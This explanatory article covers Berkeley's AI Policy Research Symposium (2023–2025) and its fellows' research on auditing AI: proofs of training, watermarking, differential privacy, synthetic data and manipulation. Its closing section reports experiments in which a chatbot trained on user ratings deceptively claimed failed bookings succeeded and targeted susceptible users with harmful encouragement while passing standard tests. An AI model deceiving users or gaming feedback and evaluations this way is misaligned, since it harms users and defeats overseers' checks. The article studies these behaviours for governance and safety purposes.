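# The UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium: speakers and AI governance research, 2023 to 2025

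## The symposium, its organisers and its speakers by year

The UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium is a public event at the University of California, Berkeley, where graduate students present a year's research on how to govern artificial intelligence. It was held three times, in April of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The students were fellows of the AI Policy Hub, a Berkeley programme that funded six of them a year. One or two better-known speakers also gave keynote talks.

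AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and technical checks by which people decide how companies and governments may build and use AI. Most of the systems at issue are trained models. Instead of a person writing rules for the model's behaviour, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on examples called training data, which may be photographs, loan records or much of the text on the internet. Even the people who produced the finished numbers find them hard to interpret. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that a trained network "performs its task according to unknown principles". A regulator or defendant who wants to know what a system learned from, or how often it makes mistakes, may therefore have to rely mostly on what the developer says, unless someone other than the developer checks those claims in an audit.

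### The AI Policy Hub

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), through its AI Security Initiative, and the CITRIS Policy Lab launched the Hub in March 2022. The Policy Lab, later called CITRIS Tech Policy, belongs to a technology institute with members on four University of California campuses. CITRIS said in its launch announcement that the first students would begin work that autumn.

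The co-directors led the two host organisations. Jessica Newman directed the AI Security Initiative (CITRIS Policy Lab, *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios*, 2024), and Brandie Nonnecke directed the CITRIS Policy Lab. At the launch, Nonnecke said she aimed to bring more disciplines into AI policy. Speaking about the first symposium, Newman said researchers should study what AI is doing now, including its technical, legal and ethical aspects, and look far enough ahead that a policy is not out of date by the time a legislature enacts it.

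The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that makes grants for work on AI, provided funding. CITRIS credits it with supporting the launch in 2022. The institute's grant page, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), lists a recommended amount of $600,000 for the Hub. It is unclear how much of the programme the grant paid for, because the institute published the page in October 2023, after the second group of fellows had started, and the page does not break the sum down by year.

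Fellows did a year's research and in return got faculty and staff mentors, training sessions, introductions to policymakers and a place on the symposium's programme. Zhouyan Liu, a fellow in the first year, described having to produce both an academic article and recommendations or some other product that the public or policymakers could use, in ExecutiveBiz's *AI Researcher Zhouyan Liu on Automated Technology Misuse, Digital Surveillance*. The symposium served the public and policy work more than the academic article. It was short, free and open to anyone who registered. The 2025 edition ran from 3:30 to 5 pm in the Banatao Auditorium of Sutardja Dai Hall, the CITRIS building. It had a keynote and six fellows, so each fellow can have had little more than ten minutes.

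### The programme

CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*, a brief account written after the event, covers 2023. The details for 2024 come from advance notices, chiefly Bay Area Science's *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium 2024*, so the topics are those the organisers planned. CITRIS's review of the year, *Shaping Technology Policy*, later confirmed one part of that programme by listing Ken Goldberg among the keynote speakers. For 2025, Bay Area Science published a notice, *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium 2025*, and CITRIS Policy Lab published an account of the day, *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance*, which matches each fellow to a subject. In the table, EECS stands for Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences.

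| Date | Keynote speakers | Fellows | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | Stuart Russell (opening), Pamela Samuelson (closing) | Doctoral students: Alexander Asemota, Micah Carroll, Angela Jin, Zoe Kahn, Cedric Whitney. Master's student: Zhouyan Liu | No talk titles in CITRIS's account. Hub-supported projects included explanations of automated decisions (Asemota), recommender systems (Carroll) and digital surveillance (Liu) |
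| 26 April 2024 | Ken Goldberg, Niloufar Salehi | EECS: Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu, Guru Vamsi Policharla. School of Information: Janiya Peters | Announced without names: cryptography for AI auditing; resistance to text-to-image generators among creators; safety "meta-principles" for generative AI; computer vision for humanitarian aid and disaster response; deception in AI systems; collective action for algorithmic accountability |
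| 22 April 2025 | Gideon Lichfield | EECS: Syomantak Chaudhuri, Jaiden Fairoze, Ezinne Nwankwo. Goldman School of Public Policy: Mengyu Han. School of Law: Audrey Mitchell. School of Social Welfare: Laura Pathak | Privacy levels that users set themselves (Chaudhuri); verifying the provenance of AI systems (Fairoze); sources of AI incident reports (Han); AI in legal proceedings (Mitchell); data-driven tools in social services (Nwankwo); stakeholder engagement (Pathak) |

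The 2023 subjects in the table come from sources other than the symposium programme. According to Russell, Carroll joined the Hub to turn research on recommender systems, the software that chooses what a person sees next on a social media or video site, into information that policymakers could use. Later that year, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined whether such systems can learn to manipulate people without any designer intending it. Asemota wrote about counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way, in *Improving the Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper that acknowledges the Hub's funding. Liu studied whether AI surveillance lets an authoritarian government suppress protest without building a police force strong enough to threaten its leaders.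 These sources do not establish what the three said on 20 April, though it is a fair guess that they spoke about the work the Hub was funding.

CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* gives Liu's name as Zhouyan Lin, but CITRIS's account of the symposium and the ExecutiveBiz interview both use Liu.

By department, the second year was the narrowest. Five of the six fellows whom CITRIS introduced in *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* were doctoral students in a single engineering department, which seems at odds with Nonnecke's aim for the programme. Their announced topics were much more varied, including disaster relief and artists' objections to image generators. The third group was more mixed, with a law student, a public policy student and a doctoral student in social welfare.

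The 2025 talks also focused more on settings where people encounter AI without choosing to. Mitchell spoke about courts, Nwankwo about social services, and Pathak about how to involve the people a system affects in its design and use. Han discussed AI incidents, in which the use of an AI system causes harm or nearly does, and where a government might find reliable reports of them. The two remaining talks were more mathematical. Chaudhuri spoke about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, and Fairoze about cryptographic ways to establish where an AI system came from. Bay Area Science had advertised a talk that year on "cryptography for AI auditing", the same phrase as in 2024, and Fairoze's is the only listed talk that fits.

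The published accounts of all three editions describe keynotes and fellows' talks but no faculty panels. On 8 December 2025, CITRIS held a symposium called Data, Democracy and Design in the same building, with panels. It was a separate event on technology policy in general, not a fourth edition. CITRIS's *Shaping the future of tech policy* reports that professors from Berkeley and UC Davis discussed algorithmic auditing and deepfake detection there, and that Ritwik Gupta, a Hub fellow two years earlier, gave a short talk on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

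### The keynote speakers

Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI and faculty director of the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI. CITRIS's account of the 2023 symposium records that Russell opened the event but does not describe the talk. Russell's views that month are still well documented, because Russell gave a public lecture, "How Not To Destroy the World With AI", in a separate CITRIS series on 5 April, fifteen days before the symposium.

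The abstract in CITRIS's *Stuart Russell on Ethical AI Decision-making* begins with the expectation that AI will eventually make better decisions than people in many real situations. Some expect humanity to lose control of its future as a result, while others expect AI to extend what people can do. Russell argued that both are right, but about different kinds of AI. The dangerous kind optimises whatever objective its designers wrote down, even when that objective leaves out something people care about. He argued that researchers can and must learn to build systems that actually benefit people. According to CITRIS's *Research Exchange lectures explore the future of AI*, he also called for a change in how companies develop AI and how nations regulate it.

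Russell was arguing the regulatory half of that case in Washington at the time. The center's *Progress Report* lists meetings on 13 and 14 April 2023 with Representative Bill Foster and with the staff of Senators Schumer, Blumenthal and Heinrich. It also lists interviews about an open letter, which Russell had signed, asking for a pause in AI development. In the same report, Russell wrote that it is not enough for a system to seem to work; someone must be able to prove that it will work in situations nobody expected. This demand is the closest link between Russell's position and the fellows' work on audits. Russell gave the example of the board game Go, in which the center's researchers had beaten superhuman programs with a simple trick that no human player would fall for.

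Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor who specialises in copyright and new technology, closed the 2023 symposium. The published account again has no summary of her talk, but she also gave a separate lecture six days later. The lecture's abstract, in CITRIS's *Pamela Samuelson on Generative AI and Copyright*, begins with a question lawyers had debated since the 1960s, whether anyone can own copyright in what a computer produces. Early opinion treated the computer as a tool like a camera, so a person who contributed to the result could claim the copyright. By 2023, in Samuelson's account, the consensus was that AI-generated text and images have no human author and so no copyright.

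Samuelson thought two other questions more urgent: whether a developer infringes copyright by using protected works as training data, and whether the model's outputs are unlawful derivatives of those works. Four recent lawsuits raised these questions, one over GitHub's programming assistant Copilot and three over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The training question is more dangerous for developers because every model uses training data, whatever it later produces. That April, Samuelson said copyright was the one existing law that "could bring generative AI systems to their knees". Poritz (2023) quoted the remark the following month in *Generative AI Debate Braces for Post-Warhol Fair Use Impact*, but attributed it only to "a lecture on AI". Samuelson gave at least two such lectures in April, so it is unclear whether the remark comes from the symposium.

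Samuelson took much the same view in a later talk. The abstract for Stanford's *HAI Seminar with Pamela Samuelson* argues that judges may find the precedents for fair use, the developers' main defence, less helpful than the developers hope, and that courts can order the destruction of models trained on a plaintiff's data.

There is less evidence about the 2024 keynotes. Bay Area Science announced that Goldberg and Salehi would speak on topics including human-robot complementarity and human-centered AI. Goldberg, a roboticist, presumably covered human-robot complementarity, the idea that robots should add to what people do well and not simply replace them. Human-centered AI fits Salehi's research on how people use and contest AI systems. Salehi also had a direct link to the Hub through a co-author, Jin, who had been a Hub fellow the year before. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi,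 2024), published at a conference in Honolulu two weeks after the symposium, is an interview study of how American public defenders challenge AI evidence in criminal cases.

Lichfield was the only keynote speaker in 2025 and the only one of the five from outside the Berkeley faculty. A former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, Lichfield was a UC Berkeley Tech Policy Fellow in 2024–25. That fellowship, which is separate from the Hub's, brought 25 people from government and business to the university. CITRIS's *Policy Lab announces new cohort of tech policy fellows* lists Lichfield in the group on AI for public services. According to CITRIS Policy Lab's one-sentence summary of the talk, Lichfield spoke about changes in technology journalism and about the duty, which is growing, of those who make policy and those who build AI to keep the technology in line with what the public values. The summary does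 not cover what Lichfield thought either group should do.

### Recordings and the Hub since 2025

The first two editions were probably filmed. A third-party index of online videos lists two titled *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium*. One runs just under 92 minutes and appears to be the 2023 edition, and the other runs a little over 85 minutes and appears to be 2024. Both lengths suit an afternoon programme, but the index has no firm dates, and neither the original videos nor a recording of the 2025 edition has turned up. A search for Russell's keynote is likely to produce only one official film, UCTV's *How Not To Destroy The World With AI* (2023), which is a 58-minute recording of the lecture of 5 April.

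There is no sign of a fourth symposium. In March 2026 CITRIS published a short retrospective, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, which gives totals of three cohorts, 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisors. The institute's policy news list, *Policy*, ran to late October 2026 with no notice of another cohort or symposium. CITRIS does have newer student programmes, including a graduate course in technology policy and a fellowship that places students in California state departments. The retrospective is written in the past tense, but CITRIS has not announced that the Hub closed.

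In the retrospective, CITRIS also claims that the fellows "helped to embed technical defense into national policy". It names no law, agency or fellow in support, and it is unclear what "technical defense" means. The closest documented tie between the Hub and a public body is the seat that Nonnecke, a director of the Hub, took on the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency in early 2025. That position gives her influence, but it is not evidence that a fellow's research changed national policy. Until CITRIS or CLTC identifies a particular rule or decision, the only evidence for the claim is CITRIS's own statement, and CITRIS is one of the programme's hosts.

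## Checking what a developer says about a model and its data

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to check a model that an insurer uses to set premiums. The auditor needs to know how the insurer trained the model, whether a disputed text or image came from the company's system, and what happened to the people whose records or pictures were in the training data. Five Hub fellows, from all three years, worked on parts of this problem. Their methods work well when the auditor can state the question in numbers, but much less well for determining whether the company had any right to the data.

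### Did the company train the model as it claims?

Guru Vamsi Policharla, a 2024 fellow, co-wrote *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* with Garg, Goel and others. The paper presents a cryptographic method for a company to prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the model or the data. The subject fits "cryptography for AI auditing" in the 2024 programme.

Policharla (2024) explained the purpose in a summary for general readers under the same title. The US Affordable Care Act lets health insurers set premiums using only five factors: location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents. An auditor with full access could search the data and training code for other factors, but companies guard both as trade secrets. Auditors have also typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. A company could also show the auditor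 one model and run another, because customers see only the model's answers. In a financial audit, the accountant certifies the same balance sheet that everyone later reads.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Garg and colleagues apply it to training in four steps:

1. **Commit.** The company turns its training data, and the random choices it will use in training, into a short string called a commitment. The string hides the data, but the company cannot later swap in other data and still match it. The auditor can supply the random choices, so that the company cannot pick ones that suit it.
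2. **Train.** The company runs the agreed training procedure on the committed data.
3. **Prove.** The company produces a second commitment, this time to the finished model, and a proof that links the two.
4. **Verify.** The auditor runs a check on the two commitments and the proof, and the check returns accept or reject.

The paper's formal definition sets three conditions. An honest run must always pass. A cheating company with realistic computing power must have only a negligible chance of getting a different model accepted. The auditor must also learn nothing, meaning that someone who had never seen the data or the model could convincingly imitate everything the auditor sees.

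The proof is the difficult step. In one technique, the company's computer simulates many separate parties that carry out the training together, each holding a scrambled share of the data. The computer commits to a record of what each party did, and the auditor inspects the records of some parties chosen at random. Garg and colleagues used 512 simulated parties. By their formula, the auditor inspects about 64 of them, and cheating escapes this check with a probability of about 1 in 2^64. The inspection keeps the company's data private because a few shares reveal nothing about it. These proofs are quick to make but very large, while another family of proofs, called zk-SNARKs, are tiny but take far too long to make. The new system uses SNARK techniques for additions and multiplications, and simulated parties for awkward operations such as rounding.

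Garg and colleagues built it for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w one batch of records at a time:

w ← w − (a/B) · Xᵀ(f(Xw) − y)

Here X holds the B records in the batch, y holds their true outcomes, the function f gives the probability, and a sets the size of each adjustment. The proof shows that the company applied this rule to the committed records at every step. The rule differs slightly from the textbook one because it replaces the curve f with straight lines and rounds all numbers to a fixed precision.

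Their test used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB, and a single pass through the data. Ordinary training takes about one second. The proof took about 70 minutes, most of it spent on checks of the data, and the auditor's side took under half a minute. The proof was less than 350 MB, under a tenth of the size of the data. That size includes an estimate for a preparatory phase that the authors did not build, and the 70 minutes excludes that phase. Even so, this was a real advance over an earlier system, which ran out of memory on a simpler model with 2,000 records.

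A valid proof ties a model to a committed dataset, even if the company stole the data or made them up. Policharla suggests that companies could also prove statistical properties of the data, and prove that every customer's answer came from the certified model, which would confirm that the audited model is the one in use. Someone would still have to choose which properties to prove. An insurer might prove that its model used only the five permitted factors, but Policharla notes that age and location help predict race and gender, so the premiums could still be unfair.

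The strongest argument against these cryptographic methods is that an auditor could simply repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a system for doing this, which took seven seconds to train and audit a model on the same logistic regression task. The company must trust the auditor with its data, though, and companies resist giving that access. If the two sides can agree on an auditor, repeating the training is better than using cryptography.

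Researchers have since moved to larger models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to networks with many layers, though they report results for one training step on a cut-down image network with ten million parameters. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing language model to a task. It also explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer because the proof has to cover every adjustment to the model, the optimiser's running records and the random sampling of data.

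Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that, for the largest models, recent studies of AI governance describe these proofs as promising but impractical for now, and that enforcement of rules about training still depends on what companies report about themselves. But for an insurer with a logistic regression, an hour or two of computing is reasonable for an audit.

### Where did this output come from?

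An auditor might also need to check whether the insurer's chatbot wrote a letter that a customer attributes to it. A watermark, a hidden pattern in AI output, could settle the matter, but most schemes use the same secret key to add and detect the pattern, so only the company can check. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) objected that anyone who wants to test a medical summary has to give it to the company, and that a court would have to ask the accused company whether the text was its own. Publishing the key would not solve this, because anyone could then add the company's watermark to any text.

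Jaiden Fairoze, a 2025 fellow, and his co-authors used digital signatures. The company signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. To hide a signature in text, the software first lets the language model write a short block as usual, 16 characters in the most compact version. It then computes a hash of the block, a fingerprint that changes unpredictably if any character changes, and signs the hash. The signature is 328 bits long, or 360 with extra bits for correcting errors.

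The model also writes the following text in blocks. For each block it proposes a continuation, and the software keeps the proposal only if its hash matches the next bits of the signature. With two bits per block, about one proposal in four matches. Sometimes only one continuation is possible, as when "Rex" has to follow "Tyrannosaurus". The software then accepts a mismatch, and the extra bits can correct up to two of these. A reader's detector hashes the same blocks, recovers the bits and checks the signature. GPT-4 Turbo graded the quality of completions of 250 prompts, and its scores did not differ significantly between marked and ordinary text.

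Paraphrasing defeats the mark because each hash depends on the exact characters in its block and in the earlier blocks of the signed stretch. If someone changes a word near the start, the detector reads the remaining bits more or less at random, with far more errors than the code can repair. The mark survives only if at least one signed stretch stays intact, and each stretch takes more than 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. Most emails are too short to contain one, and thoroughly rewording a long report breaks them all. Fairoze and colleagues concede that a determined editor can easily remove the mark, and recommend it for long texts that nobody has a reason to alter.

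A valid signature is therefore close to conclusive proof that the company's system wrote that stretch of text, but a missing signature proves very little. This weakens the paper's suggestion that a company could disown text that lacks its signature.

Marking images reliably is no easier. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) wanted a mark that nobody can forge, that anyone can check, and that survives ordinary handling such as resizing. C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a signed history to a file, is hard to forge and open to public checking, but anyone can remove the history, and changing one bit of the image breaks its link to that history. Ordinary image watermarks survive handling, but their owners have to keep the detectors secret.

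Fairoze and colleagues designed a mark with all three. The software computes an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the image looks like and should barely change when someone resizes it. It then signs the embedding and hides the embedding and signature in the image. The researchers proved that the design works if its parts do, but found that an attacker can alter an image until current embedding models give it the same description as a different one. A forger could use this to attach a genuine signature to a fake. Better embedding models were somewhat harder to fool, so the researchers think the design might eventually work, though not with today's models.

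The position had changed little by October 2026. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, write that most providers keep their detectors secret and that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and open to public checking at once. In response to Fairoze's approach, they propose giving up the cryptographic guarantee, marking text with two statistical keys and publishing one of them. In their tests, the public key gave little extra help to people removing a mark, since plain rewording already works. It did make forgery possible, but the provider could catch most forgeries by comparing the two keys. This makes the provider the final judge again, restoring the conflict of interest that Fairoze had tried to remove.

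### How much can a published result reveal about one person?

A company can train its model honestly and still expose the people in the data. If a clinic publishes its patients' average weight before and after one new patient joins, simple arithmetic gives that patient's weight. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. A procedure M has privacy level epsilon (ε) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

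Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

In differential privacy, a smaller epsilon means more privacy. At an epsilon of 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely, compared with 2.72 times at an epsilon of 1. An auditor should also ask whether the guarantee protects everything a person contributed or only a single record, a distinction made in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023). Single-record protection is much weaker for someone with hundreds of records.

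Most systems set one epsilon for everybody. Syomantak Chaudhuri, a 2025 fellow, studied what happens when people choose their own. In *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands*, Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade (2023) give a method for estimating an average in this setting and prove that no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. They also found that the users with the strictest privacy demands determine the overall error. Beyond a certain point, everyone else gets more privacy than they asked for, with no loss of accuracy.

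This example uses invented numbers and a plain weighted average, which is simpler than the paper's method. A thousand people each have a value between 0 and 1. 400 people want an epsilon of 0.1, and the other 600 accept an epsilon of 1. An agency publishes the average plus Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and whose typical size is called its "scale". For each person, the scale must be at least the amount that person can move the average, divided by their epsilon.

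With equal weights, one person can move the average by 0.001, so the strict group needs a scale of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. If each relaxed person instead counts ten times as much, the weights add up to 400 + 6,000 = 6,400. A strict person can then move the average by 1/6,400, and a scale of about 0.0016 satisfies both groups. But the strict group's share of the result falls from 40% to 6%.

| Weight of a relaxed person | Noise scale | Strict group's share | Epsilon the relaxed group gets | Typical error if the groups are alike | Average before noise if the groups differ (true value 0.54) |
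|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.01 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.54 |
| 3 times | 0.0045 | 18% | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.63 |
| 10 times | 0.0016 | 6% | 1 | 0.019 | 0.68 |

The fifth column shows the combined error from the noise and from sampling, assuming the thousand people are a random sample from a population in which half the values are 0 and half are 1. Three times is the best weight. Above that, the result depends on so few people that sampling error grows faster than the noise shrinks. The relaxed group then gets an epsilon of 0.3 although it would have accepted 1, a small example of the free privacy that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe.

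The last column shows the best objection to unequal weights, which is that they can skew the result when the groups differ. If the strict group averages 0.3 and the relaxed group 0.7, weighting by ten shifts the result by about 0.14, many times more than the reduction in noise. Such differences are easy to imagine, since people with an illness may be warier of a health survey than people without one. An agency that offers a choice of privacy levels should check whether that choice correlates with what it is measuring. If it does, equal weights are safer, despite the extra noise.

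### Did anyone ask the people in the data?

Cedric Whitney, a 2023 fellow, studied the risks of synthetic data, which are artificial examples that stand in for real ones, such as computer-generated faces for training a facial recognition system. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, argue that synthetic data can make a dataset look more diverse than it is, which they call diversity-washing, and that using such data lets companies bypass consent. The paper acknowledges the Hub's support.

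Whitney and Norman's first argument grew out of a facial recognition evaluation for which one of them had built test sets. The evaluators used commercial face-generation software that offered control over race, gender, age and lighting. When they set it to vary race at random, it produced mostly white men and women. The set looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women, but the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. Their other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which has 100,000 artificial faces based on scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans show Black men, and several other groups have fewer. Software can keep varying the hair and clothing on these faces, but that doesn't add any new people to the data.

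The consent argument concerns the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has made companies that collected data deceptively delete both the data and any models trained on it. Whitney and Norman list actions against the photo company Everalbum, Amazon's Ring and WeightWatchers' Kurbo app. Losing a model is a much harsher penalty than a modest fine. But deception cases usually depend on a lack of proper consent, and when a model is trained on synthetic faces, it is hard to say whose consent was missing.

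Whitney and Norman test the point on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged people in some protected groups as likely criminals. Rite Aid had trained the system on footage from its shops without customers' consent. The FTC brought its case on grounds of unfairness, and could also have investigated the data collection as deceptive. If Rite Aid had trained on synthetic faces instead, the FTC could only have alleged unfairness. Whitney and Norman doubt that an unfairness claim would succeed against less blatant conduct, because the FTC has settled these cases and no court has ruled on how far its power reaches. A proof of training would not help either, since the company could truthfully prove that it had used synthetic faces.

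One software package and one public dataset show that diversity-washing can happen, but not how often, and the Rite Aid argument is hypothetical. The best objection to Whitney and Norman is that collecting real faces also does harm. They acknowledge that gathering more pictures of marginalised people can expose those people to more surveillance. They also accept synthetic data that the communities concerned make for their own purposes, from material whose subjects agreed to its use. Their case is strongest against companies that keep no record of where their synthetic data came from.

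Artists have a more direct complaint, because developers trained image generators on their work. A talk announced for 2024 on creators' resistance to text-to-image generators was probably by Janiya Peters, a fellow that year, but no paper by Peters on the subject has turned up. The closest work found is Peters's presentation *Resistance to Contextual Strategies of Power*, which is about resistance in general. It argues that designers build power into everyday systems, and gives the example of New York highways that Robert Moses designed with too little clearance for buses, which separated white, middle-class drivers from people who relied on public transport. A generator's developers make a comparable choice when they treat every picture on the web as training material.

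Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. The usual reply is that a model learns from pictures much as an art student does. Samuelson was asking in 2023 whether that argument holds legally. Some artists also use the generators as a medium, so not everyone in the profession opposes them.

Those who do resist have few effective ways to do so. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, which discusses "data strikes", in which artists withhold their work, and data poisoning, in which they alter it so that it damages a model trained on it. Blocking the programs that collect pictures would be simpler, but UC San Diego reported in 2025 that most artists lack access to the tools to do this, and that those who have them do not know how to use them.

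*Collective Agency in Art-making* (Safir, Tahsin and colleagues, 2025) proposes collective bargaining and community control of data because one artist's strike would barely affect a developer. To bargain, artists would need to know whose pictures a developer used. Garg and colleagues mention that an auditor could demand proof that a committed dataset contains particular examples. This is the right kind of evidence, but their system handles only logistic regression.

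## Finding manipulation, deception and harm in systems already in use

A model can harm its users even if the company can prove exactly how it trained the model. A regulator or the company's own safety team has to decide what counts as harm, measure it, and learn about cases nobody predicted. Five Hub fellows worked on some of these tasks. Three published methods and experiments, while the symposium's notices list only a topic for the other two.

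### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues, whose paper concerns manipulation that no designer intended, describe it by four features:

- **Incentives.** Changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would earn the system more reward, the score that training pushes up.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This means a reliable pattern of behaviour, not a conscious mind.
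- **Covertness.** The person does not know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Scholars disagree about which of these are necessary. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition, but they think covertness is probably required. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it.

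A video site's software might pick each clip and earn reward for the total minutes watched over a month. It can raise its score by finding clips the viewer already likes, or by changing the viewer, for instance by starting them on a long series that they will finish only because they have already put in hours. Carroll and colleagues use a causal diagram for cases like this, with arrows running from the recommendation to the viewer's future state, and from there to later reward. Wherever such a path exists, the software has an incentive to change the viewer, even if its designers asked only for watch time.

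Software that maximises only the next click may learn to favour angry or sensational posts, but it cannot get anyone addicted in a single step. In 2023 several platforms seemed to be considering longer-term targets, partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that such targets could allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

An auditor would struggle to measure any of the four features. Incentives depend on the whole training setup, including the data, and it is often unclear how to draw the diagram. Testing for intent requires knowing whether the system foresaw the result of its action, but nobody can directly observe what a language model expects. The obvious way to measure covertness is to ask people whether a system influenced them, but they may be wrong, and the question itself encourages them to say yes.

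Identifying harm requires comparing how a person changed with how they would have changed anyway. For the video site, the comparison could be with a random feed, a feed in date order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each could give a different answer. Carroll and colleagues suggest basing the comparison on what users say they want, for example by asking them in advance how much time they want to spend on the site next month. However, the company may profit from ignoring their answers.

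Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommended using incentives, intent and covertness to define "purposefully manipulative techniques" in a draft of the EU's general law on AI. They warned against relying too much on covertness, because a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. As Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the adopted law bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Enforcement therefore depends on harm, the feature that people are most likely to dispute.

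### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbot companies face a similar problem, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated ratings to see what it would learn.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds: users who wanted support for a harmful habit, were unsure whether to try something risky, were making a booking, or asked about politics.

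Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or violence. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot often told users, who could not see the failure, that the booking had gone through. In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their profiles and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

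Standard tests missed this in the 2% experiment, where the chatbot's scores for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) were no different from before training. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead.

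All the users were simulated, the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, and the booking tool always failed, so the experiment cannot show how often real chatbots behave this way. Williams and colleagues respond that a small minority of susceptible users is enough to produce this behavior, and that a chatbot with millions of users very probably has such a minority.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement, then either chatted with the model or read a set of cards. Both the chat and the cards favoured one side. The researchers gave two versions of the model the same kind of hidden goal, but told one to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion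 again and could put part of a cash bonus behind it.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% from the second, but the first version often changed no more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with smaller changes in belief, while vilifying other people correlated with larger ones. Both versions generally influenced people more than the cards did on policy and investments, but neither had a consistent advantage on supplements.

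A safety team therefore cannot measure the harm just by counting manipulative phrases. Counting the people who changed their minds is not enough either, because some may have had good reasons. The results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so testing only Americans may not protect people in other countries.

Warning people about the influence looks more promising. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw warnings that identified the tactics in its replies and the motive behind them. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no warnings. Everyone in this comparison used a manipulative chatbot, so it doesn't measure false alarms, which could teach people to distrust good advice.

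### Deception as a change in beliefs

Marwa Abdulhai, a 2024 fellow, worked on deception in conversation. Counting false statements is a poor way to measure it, because a true statement can mislead and no speaker can mention everything. Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, instead ask whether the listener would have been better off without the conversation. They call the difference regret:

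regret = listener's expected reward without the conversation − listener's expected reward after it

A speaker who causes positive regret is deceptive. "Reward" can mean a good outcome, accurate beliefs or a mixture of the two. Suppose a seller praises a house's three bedrooms but doesn't mention that it has no garage. A buyer who needs a garage wastes an afternoon visiting it, so regret is positive even though everything the seller said was true.

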